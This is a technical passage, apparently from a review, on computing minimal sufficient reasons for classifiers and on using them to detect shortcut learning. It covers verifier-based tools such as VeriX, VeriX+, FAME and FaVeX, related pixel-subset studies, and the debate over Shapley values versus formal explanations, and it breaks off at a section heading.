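An average can miss a shortcut that rarely matters. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in 10,000, independently of the other features. Leaving it out of an otherwise complete set lowers the score by at most about 0.02 percentage points, so a reason at δ = 99% can omit it. The result also depends on the dataset. Koriche and Bounia point out that a dataset with many features covers only a negligible part of the possible inputs, so a global reason based on it may miss interactions that occur outside it.

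The paper's own algorithm covers all combinations of feature values, assuming that the features are independent and that each value has some chance of occurring. It only needs to run the classifier on inputs it selects, and it uses the outputs to estimate how strongly the class depends on different combinations of features. It then uses the strongest dependencies to choose at most k features. With high probability, the score of this set is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes/no features and ε = 0.1, this expression is 216,000 for k = 3 and about 3 trillion for k = 6. The method is therefore better suited to finding a few important features in a list of named features, such as rulers, ink and hair, than to finding a ruler made of hundreds of pixels.

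## How large a model can be handled?

The time needed to compute a minimal sufficient reason is roughly the number of queries times the time per query. The number of queries grows with the number of features. The time per query depends mostly on how many parts of the model can switch between behaviours, such as the tests in a forest or the ReLUs in a neural network. Image networks have far more features and switching parts than most models of tabular data.

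### Tabular models

A loan application might have 20 fields, so the deletion algorithm, which tries to free one feature at a time, needs only 20 queries. Izza and Marques-Silva found that this usually takes a fraction of a second for random forests of practical size. For some boosted trees, a solver can even list every reason.

These reasons hold for any values of the free features, so an auditor who suspects a field such as the postcode does not have to choose an ε. For tabular models of this size, computing time rarely limits an audit.

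The first neural networks for images to be explained this way were much smaller. Wu and colleagues point out that the ones Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018 had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished two handwritten digits. Most later experiments use three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and images in the other two have 32 × 32 = 1,024. All the results below are distance-restricted, and ε is the largest permitted change in a pixel as a share of the full range from dark to bright.

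### One pixel at a time, then in batches

VeriX, the 2022 system by Wu and colleagues, frees the least sensitive pixels first. On a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor, a reason for a handwritten digit took 175 seconds to compute at ε = 5% and contained 181 pixels on average. A reason for a traffic sign took 854 seconds at ε = 0.5% and contained 357 pixels.

Both networks are tiny, with only 20 ReLUs each. The digit network has two hidden layers of 10 neurons each. The traffic-sign network has two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, but its only ReLUs are in a later layer of 20 neurons.

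Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present a faster successor, VeriX+. On the same type of processor, they measured the effect of adding each improvement in turn for a convolutional traffic-sign network at ε = 1%:

| Version | Pixels in the reason | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 569.0 | 1,897.6 |
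| + most likely rival class first | 569.0 | 1,312.7 |
| + batches of pixels | 569.0 | 394.0 |
| + new order | 355.8 | 251.0 |

The first improvement is to start each query with the rival class that scores highest on the original image. With ten classes, the verifier has to rule out nine rivals one by one, and the query fails as soon as one of them can outscore the predicted class, so this order usually exposes a failure early.

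Testing pixels in batches by binary search saves the most time here, and it gives the same result because the pixel order doesn't change. But if no pixel can be freed, it is slower than testing pixels one at a time. By the recurrence that Wu and colleagues derive, an image of 1,024 pixels would then take 1,535 queries instead of 1,024.

The new order makes the reasons smaller. VeriX measures a pixel's sensitivity by deleting or inverting it, which is a much larger change than ε allows. VeriX+ instead lets the pixel vary by ε and passes the resulting range of values through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and VeriX+ tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. It can compute the bounds quickly and for all pixels in parallel.

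How much the order matters depends on the network. For the digit networks, the new order shortened reasons by only about 5%. But when De Palma and colleagues compared the two orders on a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs at ε = 10%, the new order reduced the sets from 852 pixels to 290. Both sets are sufficient for the same decisions, but an auditor who saw only the larger one would conclude that the network needed most of the image.

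### A smaller network in place of the original

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) aim to shorten each query by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave alike on the permitted inputs. For example, if two neurons both stay between 3 and 5, they can be replaced with one neuron whose output is the whole interval from 3 to 5. The smaller network's final scores are then also intervals, and they always include the original network's scores.

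A set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. The original network's scores lie within these bounds, so the set is also sufficient for that network.

If the test fails, the set may still be sufficient for the original network. Suppose the two neurons always have equal values and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is 0, but the smaller network replaces both values with the range 3 to 5, so the computed difference can be anything from −2 to 2. This can make a rival class seem possible when it is not.

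Bassan and colleagues start with a very small network, free as many pixels as they can, and then move to slightly larger networks to free more. Each set of remaining pixels is a subset of the previous one, and the final set is minimal for the original network. They report smaller sets and shorter computation times than earlier verifier-based methods, and they report that a small fraction of the neurons was enough to free most of the pixels.

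An auditor may be able to stop before the computation finishes. Once the solver has freed every pixel of the ruler using a small network, the auditor has a proof that changing the ruler by up to ε cannot change the decision.

### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

Freeing pixels in parallel is risky because two pixels that don't change the class when either varies alone may change it when both vary, like the ruler and the irregular texture in photo 1. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding up each pixel's worst possible effect.

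For each rival class, their system computes a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. This bound must be negative on the original image. Changing a pixel's value by up to ε can raise the bound by at most a certain amount. If, for every rival, these maximum increases for a group of pixels add up to no more than the bound's original distance from zero, all the pixels in the group can vary at once without changing the predicted class.

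The paper gives an example with three features and two rivals:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees feature 3, which takes up the smallest share of any budget, and then feature 1. Together they use 5 and 11 of the two rivals' budgets. Adding feature 2 would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 stays fixed. This greedy method does not always find the largest possible group. In one round of the experiments, it came within nine features of the optimum on average and was about ten times as fast as an exact search.

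The bounds are loose if they must cover images in which every pixel changes. FAME therefore computes them for images in which at most m pixels change, frees a group of at most that size, and then computes tighter bounds for the next round. It finally tests each remaining pixel with the same kind of bound. The set of pixels left is sufficient, but it may contain some that an exact verifier could free. An optional last stage uses VeriX+ to remove these.

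Boumazouza and colleagues tested all this on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor and 16 GB of memory, with ε = 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs. Each entry shows the average number of pixels and the time:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME with exact final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
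| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME was 25 times as fast as VeriX+. It also returned a smaller set on average, even though only the VeriX+ set is guaranteed to be minimal. This is possible because a minimal set is not always the smallest one. Running the exact final stage as well took 138 seconds and did not change the average size.

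FAME's gain in speed over VeriX+ is more convincing than its reduction in the size of the reasons. For the same digit networks and ε, Wu and colleagues had reported VeriX+ reasons of 180 and 101 pixels, smaller than those from either system in the new comparison. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's reasons were larger than those of VeriX+, and repeating the rounds enlarged them from 243 to 333 pixels.

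These four networks again have only 20 ReLUs each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a deeper network, ResNet-2B, which is a small CIFAR-10 model with five convolutional layers and two residual blocks, in which some signals skip layers. It comes from a competition for verifiers, and its developers had trained it to resist small changes. At ε = 2/255, or 0.8%, VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, while FAME finished on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

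One round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in 32 minutes, which leaves 548 pixels, more than half the image, in the explanation. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds final tests of individual pixels. These tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages are inconsistent unless they cover different images or settings.

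### Networks with 230,000 ReLUs

The largest networks in this line of work appear in a paper by De Palma and colleagues. Their system, FaVeX, exploits the similarity between consecutive queries, which often differ by a single free pixel.

FaVeX saves the cases into which branch and bound has split a query and starts the next query from them, so it doesn't have to find the same splits again. It also starts each search for counterexamples from the image where the previous search ended, which is close to a change of class, and varies only the newly freed pixel. It tests pixels in batches until a single pixel fails, then tests the rest one by one.

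For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs at ε = 10%, the average times on one Nvidia graphics processor were:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 688 |
| Batches | 477 |
| + saved cases | 275 |
| + search from the previous image | 55 |
| + switch to single pixels (full FaVeX) | 30 |

All five methods produced sets of about 287 pixels. Searching for counterexamples brought the largest gain, because a counterexample immediately settles a query that might otherwise take the verifier a long time.

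On larger networks, the verifier often times out before deciding whether a pixel can be freed. FaVeX lets these pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

The largest network has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the results were:

| Images | Treatment of undecided pixels | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Minutes per image |
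|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 25% | stay fixed | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| Digits, ε = 25% | may vary | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 6.3% | stay fixed | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 6.3% | may vary | 467 | 266 | 109 |

With the usual treatment, the computation ran for four to seven hours per image and found no counterexamples. The resulting set of pixels is sufficient, but it gives no evidence that the network uses any of them. FaVeX finds hundreds of counterexamples in less time, but its explanations still cover an average of 58% of a digit image and 72% of a photograph, based on only three images per dataset.

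Some of the earlier improvements no longer help at this size. Starting from saved cases made almost no difference, probably because a split that helps with one query is less likely to help with the next when there are so many neurons. On digits, testing pixels in batches took longer than testing them one at a time (153 minutes compared with 133) because so few batches could be freed. The better search for counterexamples still cut the time substantially on digits, but not on CIFAR-10.

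The networks also came from research on certified training, which trains networks so that verifiers can prove them robust. An auditor's network may not have this advantage. De Palma and colleagues write that explanations still take about an hour per image even for these networks, which are small by the standards of many applications.

### What this scale offers an auditor

Most of these experiments allow only changes far too small to remove a ruler from a photograph. An ε of 1% lets a pixel change by about 2.5 of its 255 brightness steps. At that setting, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel had to be held fixed for one image of a zero. The experiments on digits with ε = 25% allow much larger changes, but these still could not turn a white ruler into skin.

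Training a network to be robust makes small values of ε even less informative. When Wu and colleagues trained a digit network on deliberately altered images, the share of images for which the empty set was sufficient at ε = 5% rose from 4% to 52%. Such an image gives an auditor no pixels to examine, whether or not the network relies on a shortcut. Retraining a network to make it easier to verify does not help either, because the new network may follow different rules from the one under audit.

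The size of the reasons is another obstacle. FAME's reasons for the convolutional traffic-sign network contain 322 of 1,024 pixels. If these were scattered at random, a ruler covering 100 pixels would include about 31 of them. Finding some ruler pixels in a reason is therefore weak evidence that the ruler matters more than the rest of the image. An auditor would have to compare the share of ruler pixels in many reasons with the share expected from the ruler's area, and the order in which the solver frees pixels could distort even this comparison.

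Real photographs are also larger. A 224 × 224 image, a common size for image classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Grouping pixels into regions reduces the number of queries, but each query still has to cover the whole network.

An auditor who already suspects the ruler needs only one query about the ruler's pixels, which avoids most of this computation. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with a fast, incomplete verifier on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs at ε = 3%. The full explanation took almost two and a half hours, but an average query took 8.5 seconds. A query that lets the ruler's pixels take any value would be harder than these, and the verifier might not reach an answer. If it finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is just as reliable as on a small network.

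## Have such explanations found shortcuts in practice?

Researchers have proved for a few short texts that a network's classification depends on a name. No one has yet measured how often minimal sufficient reasons reveal a shortcut, or how often they wrongly suggest one. The most striking findings about shortcuts in image datasets come from a related method that provides no proof about the network.

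### Names and negations in short texts

La Malfa and colleagues tried their test for suspect words on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. They trained small networks on film reviews from two collections, SST and IMDB, and on tweets. The networks had three to six layers and at most 18,000 parameters, and represented each word by five numbers. The networks' accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. The researchers chose 40 texts of up to 100 words from each collection, half positive and half negative, including hard cases such as double negations.

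In three reported examples, the verdict depends on proper names. One review is about an Austin Powers film, another names the actress Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, and the third text begins "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". In each case, every set of words that is enough to fix the output includes a name. All three networks read only ten words of the text.

These proofs are weak evidence that the networks had learned names as shortcuts. The smallest explanation for the Derrida text contains seven of its ten words, including "or", "by" and "any". A verdict that depends on so many words is probably close to the boundary between the classes, where changing almost any word could change the verdict. Showing that names play a special role would require running the same test on neutral words and comparing how often verdicts depend on each. The paper doesn't make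 this comparison or report how many of the texts have verdicts that depend on a name.

The counterexample may also not correspond to any actual text. One can check this for a single name with 27 permitted replacements by trying them all, but four words with 375 replacements each allow about 20 billion combinations, which is too many to try in practice.

La Malfa and colleagues also used explanations to find out why networks made mistakes. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. They conclude from the explanation that the network took "not" as a sign of a bad review and missed the double negation. Another network made a similar mistake with a tweet that called the morning beautiful and added "isn't it". If negations are more common in negative training texts, treating them as a sign of negative sentiment is a plausible shortcut. Two examples are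 too few to establish that the networks use it. Adding and removing negations in many other texts could show whether they do.

The explanations for the less accurate networks sometimes included words such as "film" and "and", which suggests that these networks had learned irrelevant cues. Here too, the researchers judged the explanations by reading them.

The computation could be slow even for such small networks. When each number in a word's vector could change by 0.01, the faster of two algorithms took 8 seconds on average. At 0.1, it took 42 minutes, and some runs reached the two-hour limit without an answer.

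The proofs added information that Anchors, a popular and faster explanation method, does not provide. Anchors looks for a few words that nearly always preserve the output when the other words vary at random. For one type of network, its explanations of SST reviews preserved the output in an estimated 99.6% of variations. Yet a verifier confirmed only 12.5% of these explanations as robust when each remaining word could move within the box around its 15 nearest neighbours. The two checks allow different replacements, and Anchors does not guarantee robustness. Still, if an anchor omits a director's name, the auditor cannot conclude that the name has no influence.

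### Aircraft and traffic signs

Wu and colleagues used VeriX to explain a network with a more practical task. They trained the network to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using pictures from a camera on the right wing. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduced each picture to 27 × 54 grey pixels. Since the output is a distance, a reason here has to keep the estimate within a set tolerance when the other pixels change by up to 5%.

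In the six pictures that Wu and colleagues show, the network's estimates are within 20 centimetres of the true distance. The reasons mostly mark the centreline and a more distant line, which are sensible features to use. Some also include the bottom middle of the picture, where there is no line. Wu and colleagues explain that the network has to check that area for the centreline.

That interpretation is reasonable, but a network that used a stain on the tarmac could produce a similar patch of pixels. Nobody had planted a shortcut in the training pictures, so there was no known answer to compare the reasons with. Changes of 5% are also too small to erase a white line or a dark stain.

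Such a visual check can easily mislead. Wu and colleagues used both VeriX and VeriX+ to explain a network's decision on the same image of a 30 speed limit sign. The VeriX reason had 276 pixels, scattered largely over the background, while the VeriX+ reason had 117, concentrated on the number. An auditor who saw only the VeriX reason might suspect a background shortcut, but one who saw only the VeriX+ reason would probably be satisfied.

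Yet both reasons can be valid, since the two systems free pixels in different orders.

### The size of a reason as a warning sign

Wu and colleagues also tested whether large reasons indicate wrong answers. For one digit network, reasons averaged 177 pixels when the answer was correct and 399 when it was wrong. They then collected 1,000 digits and 1,000 traffic signs, half of which the networks had misclassified. For each collection, they trained a simple classifier on 700 images to predict errors from the size of the reason and the network's confidence. On the other 300 images, the classifiers were right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

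The size of a reason worked better for recognising images of the wrong kind. A digit network was given greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger reason than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time, and a randomly chosen traffic sign did about 98% of the time. The network's confidence separated digits from the other images less well, but it takes only one run of the network to compute, while a VeriX+ reason for this network took about 42 seconds.

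None of this tests for shortcuts, and a shortcut could make the warning fail. Under the rule "R or (T and B)", a harmless mole with a ruler beside it gets the wrong answer, with the reason {R}. A melanoma with both medical signs and no ruler gets the right answer, with the reason {T,B}. Treating larger reasons as suspicious would flag the correct decision and miss the one caused by the shortcut.

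### Small pixel sets without a proof

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, study what they call sufficient input subsets. These are small sets of pixels on which a network still predicts the same class with high confidence when all other pixels are masked:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and τ is the required confidence. The image x_S keeps the pixels in S and replaces every other pixel with the average colour of the dataset, which is zero after the usual rescaling. Unlike the definition of a sufficient reason, this definition uses only one value for each masked pixel, so checking a set takes one run of the network.

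The researchers find a subset by backward selection. They mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, and repeat until the whole image is masked. They then restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ, and the restored pixels form the subset. An ImageNet photograph with 89,401 pixels would take about 4 billion runs of the network, so for ImageNet they rank the pixels by gradients and mask 100 at a time. The gradients estimate the effect of every pixel from one pass through the network.

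On CIFAR-10, networks stayed at least 99% confident on subsets that averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 scattered pixels. Four people shown 100 images reduced to 5% of their pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

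Carter and colleagues then asked whether such pixels predict the class across the dataset or merely exploit a quirk of one network. They reduced every training and test image to 5% of its pixels and trained new networks on the reduced images alone. The table shows their accuracy on test images reduced in the same way:

| Network | Full images | 5% chosen by backward selection | 5% chosen at random |
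|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the same type of network on full images.

This experiment can reveal a shortcut in a dataset without any proof about a network. It only takes one classifier that succeeds on new images in which people can no longer recognise the object to show that some pattern still predicts the labels. High test accuracy then does not show that a network has learned to recognise the object. A solver's proof instead concerns what one particular network does on every permitted input, whether or not the pattern is common in the data.

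However, masking with zeros makes the results harder to interpret. A flat grey image with 50 coloured dots is unlike any training photograph, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles the full picture. Backward selection also tries many masks and keeps those that best preserve the network's confidence, so it may construct an artificial pattern that triggers the class.

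Two results suggest this. The networks were slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on the full images. The subsets also transferred badly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network relies on its own. Subsets that exploited quirks of the first network would also transfer badly.

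Training new networks does not fully remove this doubt. The first network selected the pixels that best supported its predicted class, in the test images as well as the training images, so a new network could learn to infer that class from the pattern of selected pixels.

The supplementary results make such a leak likely. A ResNet20 trained on subsets chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for ResNet20s on full images. Removing 95% of the pixels should not make the task easier unless the selection adds information. Networks trained on selected subsets also scored only 21% to 42% on full images, though Carter and colleagues point out that full images are very unfamiliar to such networks. One could test for a leak by keeping the chosen pixels in place but making them all the same colour. If accuracy stayed high, the positions alone would reveal the class.

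The random subsets avoid this problem because no network chose them. About 50 random pixels still allow roughly 50% accuracy, so even a few colours carry a lot of information about the class. Some of this information may come from the background, such as blue sky behind an aeroplane, but some must come from the object.

Replacing the hidden parts with realistic content would reduce the masking problem. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) does this for point clouds, which represent an object's shape as points in space. Masking with zeros would pile up points at the origin and leave holes in the object, so the method substitutes patches from other training shapes. It samples many substitutions and accepts a set of regions if a statistical test indicates that keeping those regions preserves the class often enough. The paper measures how reliably the regions preserve the class, how widely they apply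 and how long the search takes, but not whether the regions reveal shortcuts.

The locations of selected pixels need the same caution here as with solvers. For ResNet20, the subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their procedure broke ties between pixels. Results on set size also conflict. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The VeriX+ result was the opposite, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) also reports larger sets for misclassified images. The direction may depend on how each method changes the pixels outside the set, so an auditor cannot treat either small or large sets as a general sign of a shortcut.

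### Checking word patterns on other texts

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) mask the words of a text one by one, starting with those that seem least important, until the predicted label changes. The words left just before the change form a candidate pattern. Unlike the other studies, they then check whether the pattern works on data like the training data but fails on a different dataset, which is how Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut.

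They applied this to RoBERTa, a language model that others had trained further to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "not" in the second sentence often led the model to answer "contradiction". On data like its training data, 94.5% of those answers were correct. On a harder dataset, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 77.8 overall but 55.6 points lower on examples that contained the pattern. This is strong evidence that the model relied too heavily on negation, and it is consistent with earlier studies of the same training data.

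The method also produced patterns that nobody had reported before, such as "soon" as a sign that the second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first. For "soon", the score fell by only 6.5 points. The researchers required at least 100 examples per pattern, and with so few, a difference this small could be due to chance. They acknowledge that they could not validate the shortcuts they found, because nobody knows how the model reaches its answers.

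Minimal sufficient reasons could replace the first step by supplying candidate shortcuts that the model provably uses within the chosen domain. A second dataset would then show whether relying on them does harm.

### The missing experiment

Researchers who plant a shortcut themselves know what an explanation should reveal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes such a design for other kinds of explanation. It adds a visible signal to the training images so that models learn to rely on it, then compares each explanation with an ideal one that marks only the signal. It also uses a blinded study to test whether people can detect the reliance. No published study appears to have applied this design to reasons computed by a solver.

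A practical first test could use traffic signs. Researchers could train 20 networks on images in which a small yellow square appears on 95% of the signs in one class and 5% of the signs in the others. They could train 20 control networks on images in which the square appears equally often in every class, so that it doesn't help predict the class. Some networks in the first group might not learn the shortcut, so the researchers would add and remove the square in test images to find out which ones had.

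The auditors would receive reasons for the same 30 images from every network, without knowing what the researchers had planted or which networks had learned it. For each network, they would say whether it uses a shortcut and name the feature. Among the networks that rely on the yellow square, the detection rate is the share for which the auditors name it. The false-alarm rate is the same share among the other networks. Both rates are needed because an auditor who always answered "the yellow square" would detect every case. Any other features the auditors name would need a separate check, since the control networks may have learned shortcuts that nobody planted.

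Another group of auditors should see random sets of pixels of the same size instead of real reasons, because a yellow square is conspicuous and people might guess it from the images alone. Twenty control networks would give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The computation is feasible for small networks. De Palma and colleagues' system took about 30 seconds per traffic sign on a network with 100 ReLUs, so 1,200 explanations would take around ten hours on one graphics processor. But those 30 seconds are for pixel changes of up to 10%, which cannot erase a yellow square, so the experiment would also need a condition with much larger changes, where the solver might often run out of time. In a separate test, the researchers could specify the square as the suspected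 shortcut, run the single query on its pixels, and count the proofs, counterexamples and timeouts.

Running the same experiment on random forests, with an extra data column as the planted shortcut, would avoid the restriction to small changes. If auditors found the shortcut there but not in images, the failure on images would probably be due to the use of pixels and the limit on changes. If they missed it in both, the reasons themselves might be at fault, since they can omit a shortcut whenever other features also support the decision.

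## How do they compare with attribution methods?

Attribution methods score each feature by its contribution to an output, and researchers have already tested them on networks with planted shortcuts. These methods need no solver and can handle networks that are far too large for computing exact reasons. They also measure something different from a minimal sufficient reason, so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

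### What the methods compute

SHAP, probably the most popular attribution method, approximates Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. In the usual version for classifiers, avg(S) is the average output over all inputs that agree with the explained input on the features in S. In the ruler example, "malignant" counts as 1 and "benign" as 0. Imagine fixing the features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in this average when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

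Shapley(i) = average over all orders of [avg(S ∪ {i}) − avg(S)]

Here S contains the features that come before i. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over all inputs.

LIME creates random variants of the input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features that approximates the classifier near the input. It uses the weights as scores. If it used all sixteen photos in the ruler example and counted them equally, the ruler would get 3/4, because the classifier labels every photo with a ruler as malignant but only a quarter of those without one. Texture and border would get 1/4 each, and hair would get 0.

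Gradient saliency measures how fast a network's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. For the score 2r + t − 1.5 from the earlier example, the gradient is 2 for the ruler and 1 for the texture, so saliency ranks the ruler first even at the small ε for which the only minimal reason was the empty set. But a gradient only describes how the score behaves very close to the input. If a network computes the smaller of 1 and 2r, the gradient for the ruler is 0 at r = 1, although removing the ruler would lower the score from 1 to 0.

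Anchors, from the team behind LIME, returns a set of features instead of scores. According to *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early description of the method, Anchors looks for the shortest probabilistic reason. It does not try every set, and it uses samples to estimate the precision of those it tries. A set's precision is the probability that it preserves the output. For photo 1, {R} has a precision of 100%, while {T} and {B} each have 75%, so Anchors would very likely return the ruler.

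### Shapley values for the ruler classifier

Suppose the four features are independent and each is present in half of all photos. The exact Shapley values are:

| Photo | Ruler | Texture | Border | Hair | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ruler, texture, border, hair | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | {R}, {T,B} |
| 2: ruler, texture, hair | 5/12 | 1/24 | −1/12 | 0 | {R} |
| 3: texture, border, hair | −5/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 0 | {T,B} |

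Each row adds up to 3/8, because the output is 1 and the average over all photos is 5/8.

Hair never matters, so we can ignore it when we compute the ruler's value for photo 1. In a third of the orders, the ruler comes first and raises the average from 5/8 to 1, a change of 3/8. In another third, it follows one medical sign and raises the average from 3/4 to 1, a change of 1/4. In the last third, it follows both medical signs and changes nothing, because the average is already 1. The ruler's value is the mean of 3/8, 1/4 and 0, which is 5/24.

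On photo 2, texture and border have non-zero Shapley values, although neither is in a minimal sufficient reason. Fixing the irregular texture first raises the average from 5/8 to 3/4, because the border might still be irregular. Fixing the regular border first lowers the average to 1/2. Once the ruler is fixed, neither feature makes any difference. The Shapley values reflect these effects on the average, while the minimal reason shows only that the ruler settles the decision.

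### The dispute over Shapley values

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) treats such results as errors. It assumes that Shapley values would be closely related to which features occur in minimal sufficient reasons if they correctly captured the features' relative importance. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a counterexample in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The classifier is abstract, but it behaves like an alarm that sounds when it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors detects something.

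Suppose the alarm is on but silent because no sensor detects anything. The only minimal sufficient reason is that all three sensors detect nothing. The switch is irrelevant, because the alarm would be silent in either position. Yet the switch's Shapley value is 0.172, while each sensor's is −0.120, so ranking the features by the size of their scores would put the switch first.

The signs differ because a positive score counts towards the alarm sounding, so one could object that the switch's score doesn't mark it as a cause of the silence. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the switch can neither produce nor change the output here. They also found cases in which an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant feature with the same sign.

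They checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes/no features, on all sixteen inputs each, to see how common such cases are. In 61.7% of the classifiers, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. This happened in about 10% of the roughly one million individual decisions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in only 0.16%. Most of these classifiers are arbitrary tables of outputs, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that examples exist for any number of features above two or three, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found some in publicly available decision trees and decision diagrams.

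The best reply is that Shapley values measure something different. Knowing that the alarm is switched on doubles its chance of sounding from 3/16 to 3/8, and the score correctly reflects this. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) does not defend Shapley values, but it supports the distinction. It points out that they depend on what a feature adds to arbitrary sets of features, so they cannot summarise the minimal reasons alone. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect*, a newsletter post by mindfulmodeler, offers a more general defence. It accepts many criticisms of SHAP and similar methods as guidance for research, but not as grounds for giving the methods up.

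The critics have since narrowed their claim. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* argues that using Shapley values is not itself the problem. As *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains, Shapley values depend on a characteristic function, which assigns a number to every set of features. That number can be the average output, or it can be 1 for every sufficient set and 0 for every other set. With the second choice, the ruler scores 2/3 and the two medical signs score 1/6 each in photo 1, while in photo 2 the ruler scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Under this function, irrelevant features always score 0 and relevant ones always score above 0. By July 2026, Marques-Silva was presenting a corrected method called nuSHAP in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026).

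For an auditor looking for shortcuts, the corrected scores can be less useful than the ordinary Shapley values. On photo 3, neither the only minimal sufficient reason nor the ruler's sufficiency-based score, which is 0, reveals that the classifier uses rulers. The ruler's ordinary Shapley value is −5/24, which proves that it does. A nonzero value means that fixing the feature changes the average output for some set S of other features already fixed, so the average must differ between the feature's possible values. With independent features, this requires two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different classes. The scores that Marques-Silva and Huang criticise can therefore reveal a shortcut that a complete list of minimal reasons for the same decision would miss.

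This argument has two limits. A Shapley value of 0 doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. In about 4% of the decisions that Marques-Silva and Huang checked, a relevant feature scored exactly 0. The argument also fails if the averages cover only realistic inputs and the features are correlated. Suppose a classifier uses only the ruler, and half of all photos have both a ruler and hair while the rest have neither. Fixing either feature then determines the output, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/4, even though the classifier ignores hair.

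In practice, the scores are also approximate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP tool's scores with exact Shapley values on classifiers for which the exact values can be computed quickly. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order. A small non-zero score from the tool is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses a feature, even when a non-zero exact value would prove it.

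### Anchors under exact checking

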